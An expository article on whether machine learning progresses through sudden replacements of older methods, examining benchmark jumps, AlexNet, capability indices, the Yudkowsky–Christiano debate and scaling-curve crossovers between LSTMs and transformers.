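# Whether machine learning advances in sudden waves that make earlier methods obsolete

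## The claim that new methods wipe out old ones

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). They compare methods by running them on a benchmark, which consists of a fixed dataset, a task and a score. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is the state of the art.

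In the 2000s, people commonly used the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They usually had to design its input measurements by hand, such as the directions of edges in a photograph. A neural network can learn such measurements during training. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which weights its inputs, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the result. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

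Several network designs recur in this history. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across a whole image, so it can recognize a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one place. A recurrent network processes a sentence or recording one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that adds gates to control what stays in the summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes a whole sequence at once and computes, for each word, how much weight to give every other word.

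Deep networks are now used for most of the tasks that other methods handled twenty years ago. Some researchers make the broader claim that the field advances through abrupt replacements, and that most earlier methods stop mattering after each one.

### The claim in its clearest form

In 2022, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, argued that research on algorithms, network designs and training techniques often loses all its value when a better technology quickly drives out older ones. They called this "creative destruction", a phrase borrowed from economics. In their view, language techniques from before BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, had lost nearly all relevance. They also held that many vision techniques from before AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, had almost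 no influence left, and that deep learning had more or less solved speech recognition. They added that after each of these events, methods tended to work with little adjustment and to perform much better.

They also predicted that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, would probably soon meet the same fate. Large-scale models had not yet transformed the field, and its methods needed careful tuning of many settings to give reasonable results at all. They also often assumed that only the present state of the world affects what happens next, and language researchers had already dropped models with that assumption.

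They thought datasets, research communities and safety culture (the shared habits that lead people to take risks seriously) would survive. For someone in the late 2000s trying to make future AI safer, hardly any algorithm from that time would have carried over to 2022. A dataset might have, and people certainly would have, because more safety researchers in 2009 would have meant more professors teaching more students in 2022.

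The same researchers therefore advised people working on safety to prefer deep learning to reinforcement learning when developing techniques, and to put effort into datasets and the research community. They thought the worst choice was a technique that fit only current methods and did nothing to build the field, since nothing of it would remain once those methods were replaced. They also saw a reasonable chance that deep learning would last, and wanted work that would be useful either way.

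The three examples use somewhat different tests: relevance for language, influence for vision, and, for speech, whether a problem remains to be solved. A technique can lose its influence because something else beats it, or because students stop learning it. The safety researchers themselves recorded a case that fits badly with the idea of sudden leaps. In object detection, where a program has to find and identify the things in a picture, deep learning replaced the old methods, but performance continued along its existing trend. They also found that progress on heavily studied benchmarks in general had been roughly steady, at least on a logarithmic scale.

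### Smooth growth out of separate jumps

They reconciled the two observations with a model: what looks like smooth exponential growth may be many S-shaped jumps added together. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off. The standard formula is σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ). Suppose that method number *i* arrives around time *tᵢ* and eventually adds an amount *aᵢ* to performance. Total progress is then

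P(t) = a₁·σ(t − t₁) + a₂·σ(t − t₂) + a₃·σ(t − t₃) + …

Each method eventually stops improving, but total progress continues as long as new methods keep arriving. Equal jumps at equal intervals add up to roughly a straight line. Exponential growth requires each jump to be larger than the last by a constant factor, and replacing old methods with new ones doesn't guarantee that.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, multiply the curves instead. They work with the time horizon, a measure that METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, has tracked for models released since 2019: the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. They split a language model's horizon into the contribution of the base model and the contribution of reasoning, the later training that gets a model to work through a problem step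 by step:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. Ge and colleagues prove that a plain product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as the components level off one by one, and stops growing when the last one does.

If the contributions of different methods are added, removing one loses only that method's share of the total, but if they are multiplied, removing the base model reduces the horizon to zero, however good the reasoning is. Ge and colleagues chose to multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model. If they are right, one of the main advances in language models since 2024 built on the method before it rather than making it obsolete.

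Their paper also suggests that a plateau may be near, though later data fit this suggestion less well. They fitted curves to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A single S-curve put the steepest point of progress at June 2025, which had already passed. The two-part model put it at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. They offered this as a plausible alternative to endless exponential growth, and warned that the errors of their single curve and of METR's exponential are not directly comparable.

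METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's current fit has it doubling about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. This faster rate is hard to reconcile with a slowdown from mid-2025. However, Metavert notes that the measurement omits the newest models and that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

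### Other versions of the claim

The vocabulary was in use before 2022. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning (2015) wrote that deep learning "waves" had lapped at computational linguistics for several years, and that 2015 seemed to be the year when "the full force of the tsunami" hit the field's major conferences. He also reported that the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, at a workshop in Lille that summer, compared the field to a rabbit in the headlights, waiting for deep learning to flatten it.

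People who borrow Manning's word tend to leave out the rest of his article, in which he tells language researchers, "Don't panic." Speech recognition had seen dramatic gains, with Google reporting that an LSTM had cut the errors in its voicemail transcripts by 49%. In higher-level language tasks, Manning saw only modest improvements, and he thought they might well stay modest. Most of them came from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, which researchers could add to a system without building a deep network. He also held that the field's real subject was language rather than the best learning method, so its problems would not go away. Deep learning had drawn wide attention from language researchers by 2015, but larger gains came three years later, when BERT began breaking records on many language tasks.

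Ten years before Manning's article, machine translation researchers had a similar scare. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 keynote by Franz Och of Google, as remembered by a co-author who attended. Och showed a chart on which translation quality rose steadily with the amount of training text, up to more than a trillion words. Within a minute or so, listeners concluded that years of research had become inconsequential. But Och's system used a kind of method the field already had, trained on far more text, and translation research went on to flourish.

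Saphra and colleagues agree that progress is not continuous and new paradigms can bring abrupt improvements. Their list of what lasts only partly overlaps with the one from 2022. They name better evaluation, data for languages that have little of it, and attention to hardware trends.

More recent versions of the claim come from people who lived through a replacement. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers, who described a shift of method every few years. In their account, a rush of papers applies the new method to everything, then people spend a slower period looking for its flaws, until an exploratory project sets off the next rush. One researcher complained that everybody collapses onto one approach and "everything else gets abandoned." The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023. OpenAI released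 ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months, which must have affected what people remembered.

Quanta Magazine (2025) collected similar memories from 19 current and former researchers. Julian Michael, a doctoral student when BERT appeared, recalled how many projects people "dropped on the floor". Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that ChatGPT made many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappear in a day. How sudden the change was depends on the starting date. Ray Mooney, who leads an AI laboratory in Texas, remembered the original transformer paper of 2017 as interesting but not an immediate breakthrough, and Thomas McCoy's research team dismissed transformers that summer as "a flash in the pan". BERT appeared more than a year after the paper, and ChatGPT another four years after that.

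These accounts are good evidence of what researchers felt and did, but weaker evidence of what the older methods could still do, because researchers can abandon a project without testing its method against the new one.

The usual reason for expecting more such episodes comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton that the safety researchers cited in 2022. Sutton argues that researchers who want quick results build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, but as computation gets cheaper, general methods that make use of it overtake those systems "by a large margin". This is a good argument against hand-crafted methods, but it is much less informative about whether one general method will replace another. On this reasoning, a method that already turns extra computation into better results should be fairly safe from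 replacement.

### Four questions in place of one

"New methods wipe out old ones" combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. It seems better to ask four separate questions about any replacement.

1. Did the best score jump? A score jump is a rise in the best score well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. A new record alone does not count, since benchmarks produce new records all the time.
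2. Did the leading method change? A change of leader is the moment at which a different kind of method becomes the best on a task, with or without a score jump.
3. Did researchers move quickly? The takeover is the rise in the new method's share of papers, competition entries or systems in use.
4. Did the old method become obsolete, or only unused? An obsolete method loses on a task at every realistic budget of data, computation and cost. A method can go out of fashion long before that point, or without ever reaching it.

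Obsolescence is the hardest of these to establish, because people stop improving a method once they abandon it. A neural network that a hundred people tuned last month will probably beat a support vector machine that nobody has touched for ten years, partly because of the tuning. A fair test gives the older method the same tuning, data and training recipe as its rival. Researchers can also return to an abandoned method. The encoder–decoder design, in which one part of a network converts a sentence into numbers and another generates the translation from them, dates from 1997, as Saphra and colleagues point out, and researchers revived it in 2013 once graphics processors had made such networks practical to train.

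A new method can quickly replace an old one without a jump in scores. Suppose that researchers compare methods for recognising birds by their song on a benchmark of 50,000 recordings. Support vector machines have held the record for years, and the best accuracy has risen by one point a year, from 83% to 86%. The next year a neural network takes the lead with 87.2%, only 0.2 points above the old trend. Two years later, nine in ten papers on birdsong use neural networks, and nobody submits a support vector machine any more.

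Suppose a park ranger wants to detect one rare owl using 60 recordings and a cheap battery-powered device. She carefully tunes both a support vector machine and a neural network, and the support vector machine gets 81% right, compared with 70% for the network. Researchers have abandoned the older method, but it is not obsolete. A count of papers would suggest that neural networks had wiped it out, though the year this happened would be hard to find on a plot of record scores.

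## How large the jumps on benchmarks are

The size of a score jump depends on how one draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, developed a procedure for this while looking for cases of sudden progress in the history of technology.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the extra years the old trend would have needed to get as far. A researcher works out the average yearly progress over the earlier records, divides the newest gain by that rate, and subtracts the time that actually passed:

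excess years = (new record − previous record) / earlier progress per year − years since the previous record

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 equals 100 years of progress at that rate, but it took only five, so the excess is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has no excess.

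AI Impacts looks for jumps that put a record at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". A researcher also judges whether the new record clearly departs from an established trend, and calls the jump "robust" if it does. AI Impacts normally leaves out cases with fewer than two earlier records, because these don't establish a trend.

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, only just qualifies. The contest began in 2010. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The 2010 winner got 28.2% wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists error rates of 25.8% for the 2011 winner, a team from Xerox, and 16.4% for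 AlexNet.

The ImageNet error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet and by 9.4 points the next year, with AlexNet. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* argues that error rates are unlikely to fall in a straight line, because getting from 50% to 49% should be much easier than getting from 2% to 1%. It repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which treats every halving as equal progress, and with the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of photographs per mistake.

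| Scale | Progress, 2010–2011 | Progress, 2011–2012 | Years at the old rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | about 3 years |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | about 4 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | about 6 years |

AlexNet stays below the ten-year threshold on all of these scales, but the earlier trend rests on only two contests, which weakens this as evidence against a break. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so there is no way to tell from the data whether 2011 was a typical year. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If Xerox's program had got 27.3% wrong instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's result would have been 11 years ahead of the trend in raw error.

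Comparing AlexNet with the other entrants of 2012 avoids this problem. The others all mislabelled at least a quarter of the photographs, so without AlexNet the record would have improved by less than a percentage point that year. An experienced team from Oxford got 27.0% wrong, worse than the winning result of 2011. The gap between AlexNet and its rivals was large, though nobody can say with much confidence how far ahead of schedule AlexNet was.

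Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the team reached this figure with additional submissions trained on extra images from ImageNet's autumn 2011 release. The 16.4% result, achieved without those images, is fairer to compare with earlier winners. Using 15.3% would raise the excess to 3.4, 4.9 or 7.1 years, depending on the scale.

### A jump or the start of a faster trend

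AlexNet looks less exceptional when later contests are included. The table compares the winners' error rates in two ways, using the figures in *Introduction to Computer Vision* and the 2011 result.

| Winners compared | Fall in error per year | Share of remaining errors removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | 2.4 points | 9% |
| 2011 to 2012 (AlexNet) | 9.4 points | 36% |
| 2012 to 2014 | 4.9 points | 36% |
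| 2014 to 2015 | 3.1 points | 47% |
| 2015 to 2017 | 0.7 points | 21% |

The error rate fell by far the most percentage points in 2012. As a share of the remaining errors, progress in 2012 was no faster than in the two years after it, and slower than in 2015. By that measure, AlexNet began a period of faster progress. The later winners were also convolutional networks, so these networks made most of their proportional gains after taking the lead.

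Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found the same pattern in much older technologies. The first Egyptian pyramid broke the trend in building height and began a century in which the record more than doubled again. In 1987 a new superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, worked at a far higher temperature than any before it, and it was also part of a rapid series of discoveries. Grace suggests that a new technology may change the rate of progress more than it causes a single jump.

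In her survey of 37 technological trends, she found ten large, robust breaks and five robust ones equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress. She lists AlexNet among the cases without a robust break. These figures probably exaggerate how common breaks are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had already suggested as examples of sudden progress.

The choice of trend curve can matter much more than it does for AlexNet. Grace puts the steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster and faster towards a fixed date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

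### Bursts across many benchmarks

AlexNet is one case, and people remember it because it was dramatic. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) looked at 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, using scores from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. To compare the shapes of the score histories, they kept those with at least five records spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks. A benchmark can have several histories because researchers often score it in more than one way.

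They used a self-organising map, a neural network that groups similar curves, to sort the histories by shape:

- 460 histories (43%) showed continuous growth.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then stayed near their highest value.
- 241 (22%) stagnated and then rose in a burst.

Late bursts are common, but steady growth is about twice as common. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet to illustrate continuous growth, even though its record includes a large jump. In a long enough series of records, one such jump need not determine the overall shape.

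To compare steps on tests with different scoring systems, they calculated relative improvement:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Here Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the one before it, M the final record and A the first. If a benchmark has successive records of 60%, 70%, 72%, 88% and 90%, the total gain is 30 points and the steps have relative improvements of 0.33, 0.07, 0.53 and 0.07. These values always add up to one, because the formula gives each step's share of the progress so far. It does not measure how large that progress was. On a benchmark where the record has risen by only two points in total, a one-point step has a relative improvement of 0.5. Later records also change the earlier values. If somebody reaches 100% on the example benchmark, the value for the 16-point step drops from 0.53 to 0.40.

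Missing results can also create apparent bursts. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers and estimated that the repository held only about a third of all record results. If two consecutive records are missing, three ordinary steps look like one big one. A flat stretch may also mean that nobody was working on the benchmark. If researchers ignore a benchmark for five years and then run a current model on it, the score jumps even though the progress happened gradually elsewhere. AI Impacts' formula would subtract those five years, but the sorting by shape doesn't correct for them.

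Large relative improvements on language benchmarks clustered around 2018 and 2019, when BERT and similar models arrived. Ott and colleagues think this may reflect a real increase in ability while scores still had room to rise. This partly supports the idea that new methods suddenly replaced older ones in language, though the clustering alone doesn't show which methods caused the improvements. In vision, they found a wide range of patterns that "elude simple narratives".

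### Tests that run out of room

Once the record on a benchmark reaches 97%, a new method can raise it by at most three percentage points. Mislabelled questions may make the possible gain even smaller. A new method could then replace earlier ones without a noticeable change in the scores.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how often this happens on 60 benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to its apparent ceiling and their differences are too small to separate from chance. Their index compares the gap between the first model's score, s₁, and the fifth's, s₅, with the expected error in that gap, SE:

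saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

A value near one means that the leaders are practically tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, at 0.7 or above. The share was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those over five, although the rise with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions.

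The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions in a test. Akhtar and colleagues didn't want a few very large tests to dominate the comparison, so they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 93%. With 100 effective questions, the expected error in the gap is 3.4 points and saturation is 0.70, which counts as high. With all 10,000, the error is a tenth as large and saturation is practically zero. When the researchers switched to the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. They report that most of the others moved to a neighbouring band.

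They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models cluster at a low score. A stagnant benchmark can start to separate models again after a new kind of model arrives, as happened in mathematics with reasoning models. Its top scores would stay flat and then rise suddenly, the pattern Ott and colleagues found in 241 histories.

An S-curve fitted to the best scores may not reliably show when a method will stop improving. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared a straight line with two kinds of S-curve on five language-model benchmarks, using a criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. An S-curve fitted best on three benchmarks and a straight line on two. However, each series had only seven to ten records, and the S-curves had four parameters.

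For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the S-curve fit clearly better than the straight line, scoring 16.7 against 29.6 (lower is better). For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two were nearly tied at 25.9 and 27.0. The best curve for the programming test HumanEval levelled off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. Even a good S-curve fit on a single test would be weak evidence that a method was exhausted, since any percentage score must eventually stop rising.

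### Trend breaks in combined indices

One way round the ceilings is to combine many tests, so that harder ones take over as easier ones fill up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. For a similar index of mathematics, the group estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and takes the chance of a correct answer to be

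p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, σ the S-shaped function used earlier, and *a* a measure of how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability brings that to 73%, and another to 88%. The scores can keep rising after any single test is full. On the ECI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

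Epoch AI looked for a trend break in data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set records. The researchers compared the fit of one straight line with that of two lines joined at a point. The best fit put the join at 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Two lines beat one in about 80% or 90% of resamples, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. Because the lines had to meet, this method could detect a change in the rate of progress but not a sudden jump.

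OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and a few weeks after the end of the interval for its date. This timing makes it hard to attribute the whole change to those models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index). On those measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single line predicted best on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools.

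Epoch AI is cautious about naming a cause, because developers began to use more computation for each answer, more reinforcement learning in training, and written-out reasoning, all within a few months. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The three measures that sped up rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

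The ECI data allow AI Impacts' procedure to be applied to the first reasoning models. The record rose from 126.2 points with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about three points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-mini scored 136.6. At three points a year, the 6.6-point gain would have taken 2.2 years, so o1-mini was about two years ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, fitted partly to later releases, rises by six points a year, which reduces the lead to about 11 months. Both figures are smaller than AlexNet's three to six years. The comparison is rough because a year of progress on one scale may not represent the same effort or improvement as a year on another.

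The faster pace has raised scores more than the initial jump did. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis put the pace at 14 points a year. If the old line had continued, it would have reached about 146 points by November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 174. The jump at the start of the reasoning line accounts for only about five of the 28 points between that score and the old line.

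Fable 5.2 may be a small jump. The previous record was 169, and the new model scored about five months ahead of the trend for reasoning models, which pointed to 168 that week. But its score was just inside the 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, and Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point".

When a speed-up is estimated from only the last few models in a series, the result can vary widely. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index when it tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the results for two possible starting dates. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The later start leaves only two models from which to estimate the faster trend.

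Progress can also speed up without a new kind of method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.) METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

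The news site The Decoder counted 17 changes at the top of the ECI after February 2024, with models holding the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for about a year. Most of the changes were new versions of the same kind of system overtaking one another by small margins, so the quick turnover is not evidence that new methods were replacing old ones that often.

A single index can also hide a jump in one skill. Krakauer found that a single general ability could explain 92% of the variation between models from 2023 and early 2024 on four benchmarks, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is only a hint that abilities are starting to diverge. If they are, the ECI will average a jump in mathematics with slower progress in other areas.

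### Yudkowsky and Christiano on broken trends

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued at length over whether progress toward powerful AI would follow visible trends or break from them. The question matters for safety because gradual progress gives people time to notice and fix problems in weaker systems.

Christiano expected mostly continuous progress, for economic reasons. When many people compete to improve something valuable, they take the available gains early, and somebody builds a system that is good enough to be worth using before anyone builds a slightly better one that does the job extremely well. Large jumps should therefore occur mainly where few people have been trying. He still expected progress to be fast. In a 2018 essay he had predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one, and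 either would be far faster than growth today.

Yudkowsky thought this gave too much credit to trends people pick out afterwards. A smooth curve for one measure, such as how well a model predicts text, doesn't show when a particular ability will appear or how much it will matter. He also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, but no steady series of chimpanzee achievements led up to humans going to the Moon. He thought a field can also overlook a good approach for years, so competition doesn't guarantee small steps.

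Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on, because they expected similar things over the next few years. They eventually gave probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky came closer, but 16% is only twice Christiano's figure, so the result only doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by then, and neither system solved it.

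AlexNet does little to settle the argument. The contest was two years old and few entrants had tried neural networks, so Christiano can say that neural networks were a neglected approach. Yudkowsky can reply that he had in mind just such a case, where a whole field neglects the best approach. The histories collected by Ott and colleagues would be more useful if they recorded how much effort went into each benchmark. If Christiano is right, the 241 late bursts should be concentrated on benchmarks that few people worked on, but sorting the histories by shape can't show whether they are.

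The ECI is a better test because the top companies on it were spending enormous sums throughout. The jump with the first reasoning models equaled one or two years of progress, which fits Christiano's expectation of modest steps in crowded fields. But extending the trend of 2023 and early 2024 would have given a badly wrong forecast for late 2026. This looks more like a change of pace than a sudden leap, and both men's views allowed for that.

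Smooth progress on an index also doesn't rule out the kind of break that worried Yudkowsky, as Grace's history of transatlantic flight shows. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, but they could not compete for the fastest crossing until they could fly the whole way. In 1919 the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had been able to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. A method that improves for years below the record can overtake an older one in the same way. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar break, the arrival of intercontinental missiles, by watching rockets improve faster than planes.

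## When growing computing budgets change which method is best

Aeroplanes started out worse than ocean liners but overtook them by improving faster. One machine learning method can overtake another even if nobody improves either, because training budgets keep growing and a method that does badly on a small budget may do best on a large one.

### Scaling curves and where they cross

Researchers have mostly studied this in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The usual measure is the loss. For each token it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over a long text. Lower is better. More training compute reduces the loss, but only down to a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part above the floor is the reducible loss, which tends to fall as a power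 of the training compute, C:

older method: a·C^(−α)

newer method: b·C^(−β)

The exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as the budget grows. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, each formula is a straight line, and a larger exponent makes it steeper. Researchers call such a line a scaling curve.

Suppose the newer method has both the larger constant (b > a) and the larger exponent (β > α). It is worse at small budgets, but it catches up. The curves meet at the budget C* where a·C*^(−α) = b·C*^(−β). Rearranging gives C*^(β−α) = b/a, so

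C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

The compute-equivalent gain, f, is how many times less training compute the newer method needs to match the older one. If the older method uses C, the newer one uses C/f, and equal losses mean that a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β). Solving for f and substituting C* gives

f(C) = (C/C*)^(1−α/β)

The gain is below one before the curves cross, equals one where they cross, and grows without limit at larger budgets, so the newer method is a scale-dependent improvement. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every budget and the curves never cross.

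In an invented case with a = 10, α = 0.05, b = 40 and β = 0.08, the crossing is at 4^(1/0.03), or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training compute | Older method's reducible loss | Newer method's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hundredth of C* | 1.25 | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| C* | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 times C* | 0.79 | 0.69 | 5.6 |

If budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 each year, they take about 6.5 years to get from the top row to the bottom one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about a factor of five each year, which would shorten this to 5.7 years.

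If people test both methods all along, the lowest recorded loss doesn't jump when the leader changes at C*, because the two methods have the same loss there. After that point, it falls by 10.7% a year instead of 6.8%.

The record jumps only if the newer method is first tried at a budget well past the crossing, either because nobody had invented it sooner or because nobody had thought it worth testing. If the first trial comes at 100 times C*, the record falls at once from 0.79 to 0.69, which would have taken the older method about two years of budget growth. That is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To reach that threshold with these slopes, the first trial would have to come at about 16 billion times C*.

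Crossings are also hard to predict. The formula raises b/a to the power 1/(β−α), and this exponent is 33 here, so small errors in the slopes move the crossing a long way. If b is unchanged, the curves cross near 10¹⁷ FLOP when β is 0.085 instead of 0.08, and near 10²⁴ when it is 0.075. With computing budgets growing 4.1 times a year, those crossings are about 11 years apart.

Even the size of the gain depends on which method's score is the target. At 100 times C*, the newer method can match the older one's score with 5.6 times less compute, but the older method would need 15.8 times more compute to match the newer one's. The two numbers would be the same if the curves were parallel. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises this problem for any comparison between years. Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on how hard the target score is to reach. In image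 recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that they could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

The same reasoning applies to other resources, such as the amount of translated text that a translation system learns from.

### LSTMs and transformers on growing budgets

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured scaling curves for the most important change of method in language modelling, from LSTMs to transformers. They also asked how much the many smaller improvements since 2017 had added.

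They tested the smaller improvements with ablations, experiments that swap out one component at a time. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
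| A newer way of encoding word positions (rotary) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each unit (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

Together, these gains amount to less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the newer choices at once to build a "retro" transformer like the original. Multiplying the separate results gave an expected gap of 3.55 times between it and a modern one, but the actual gap was 1.33 times. They suggest that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so putting one old part into it does more harm than that part did in the original network. If that's right, combining the results of separate ablations will exaggerate progress.

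They then trained modern and retro transformers (up to 29 million parameters) and LSTMs (up to 20.5 million) on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network, assumed a loss floor of 1.9, and fitted curves to the best results at 10¹⁶ FLOP and above.

| Network | Constant | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
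| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly parallel curves, while the LSTM's is clearly flatter. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, which took the transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

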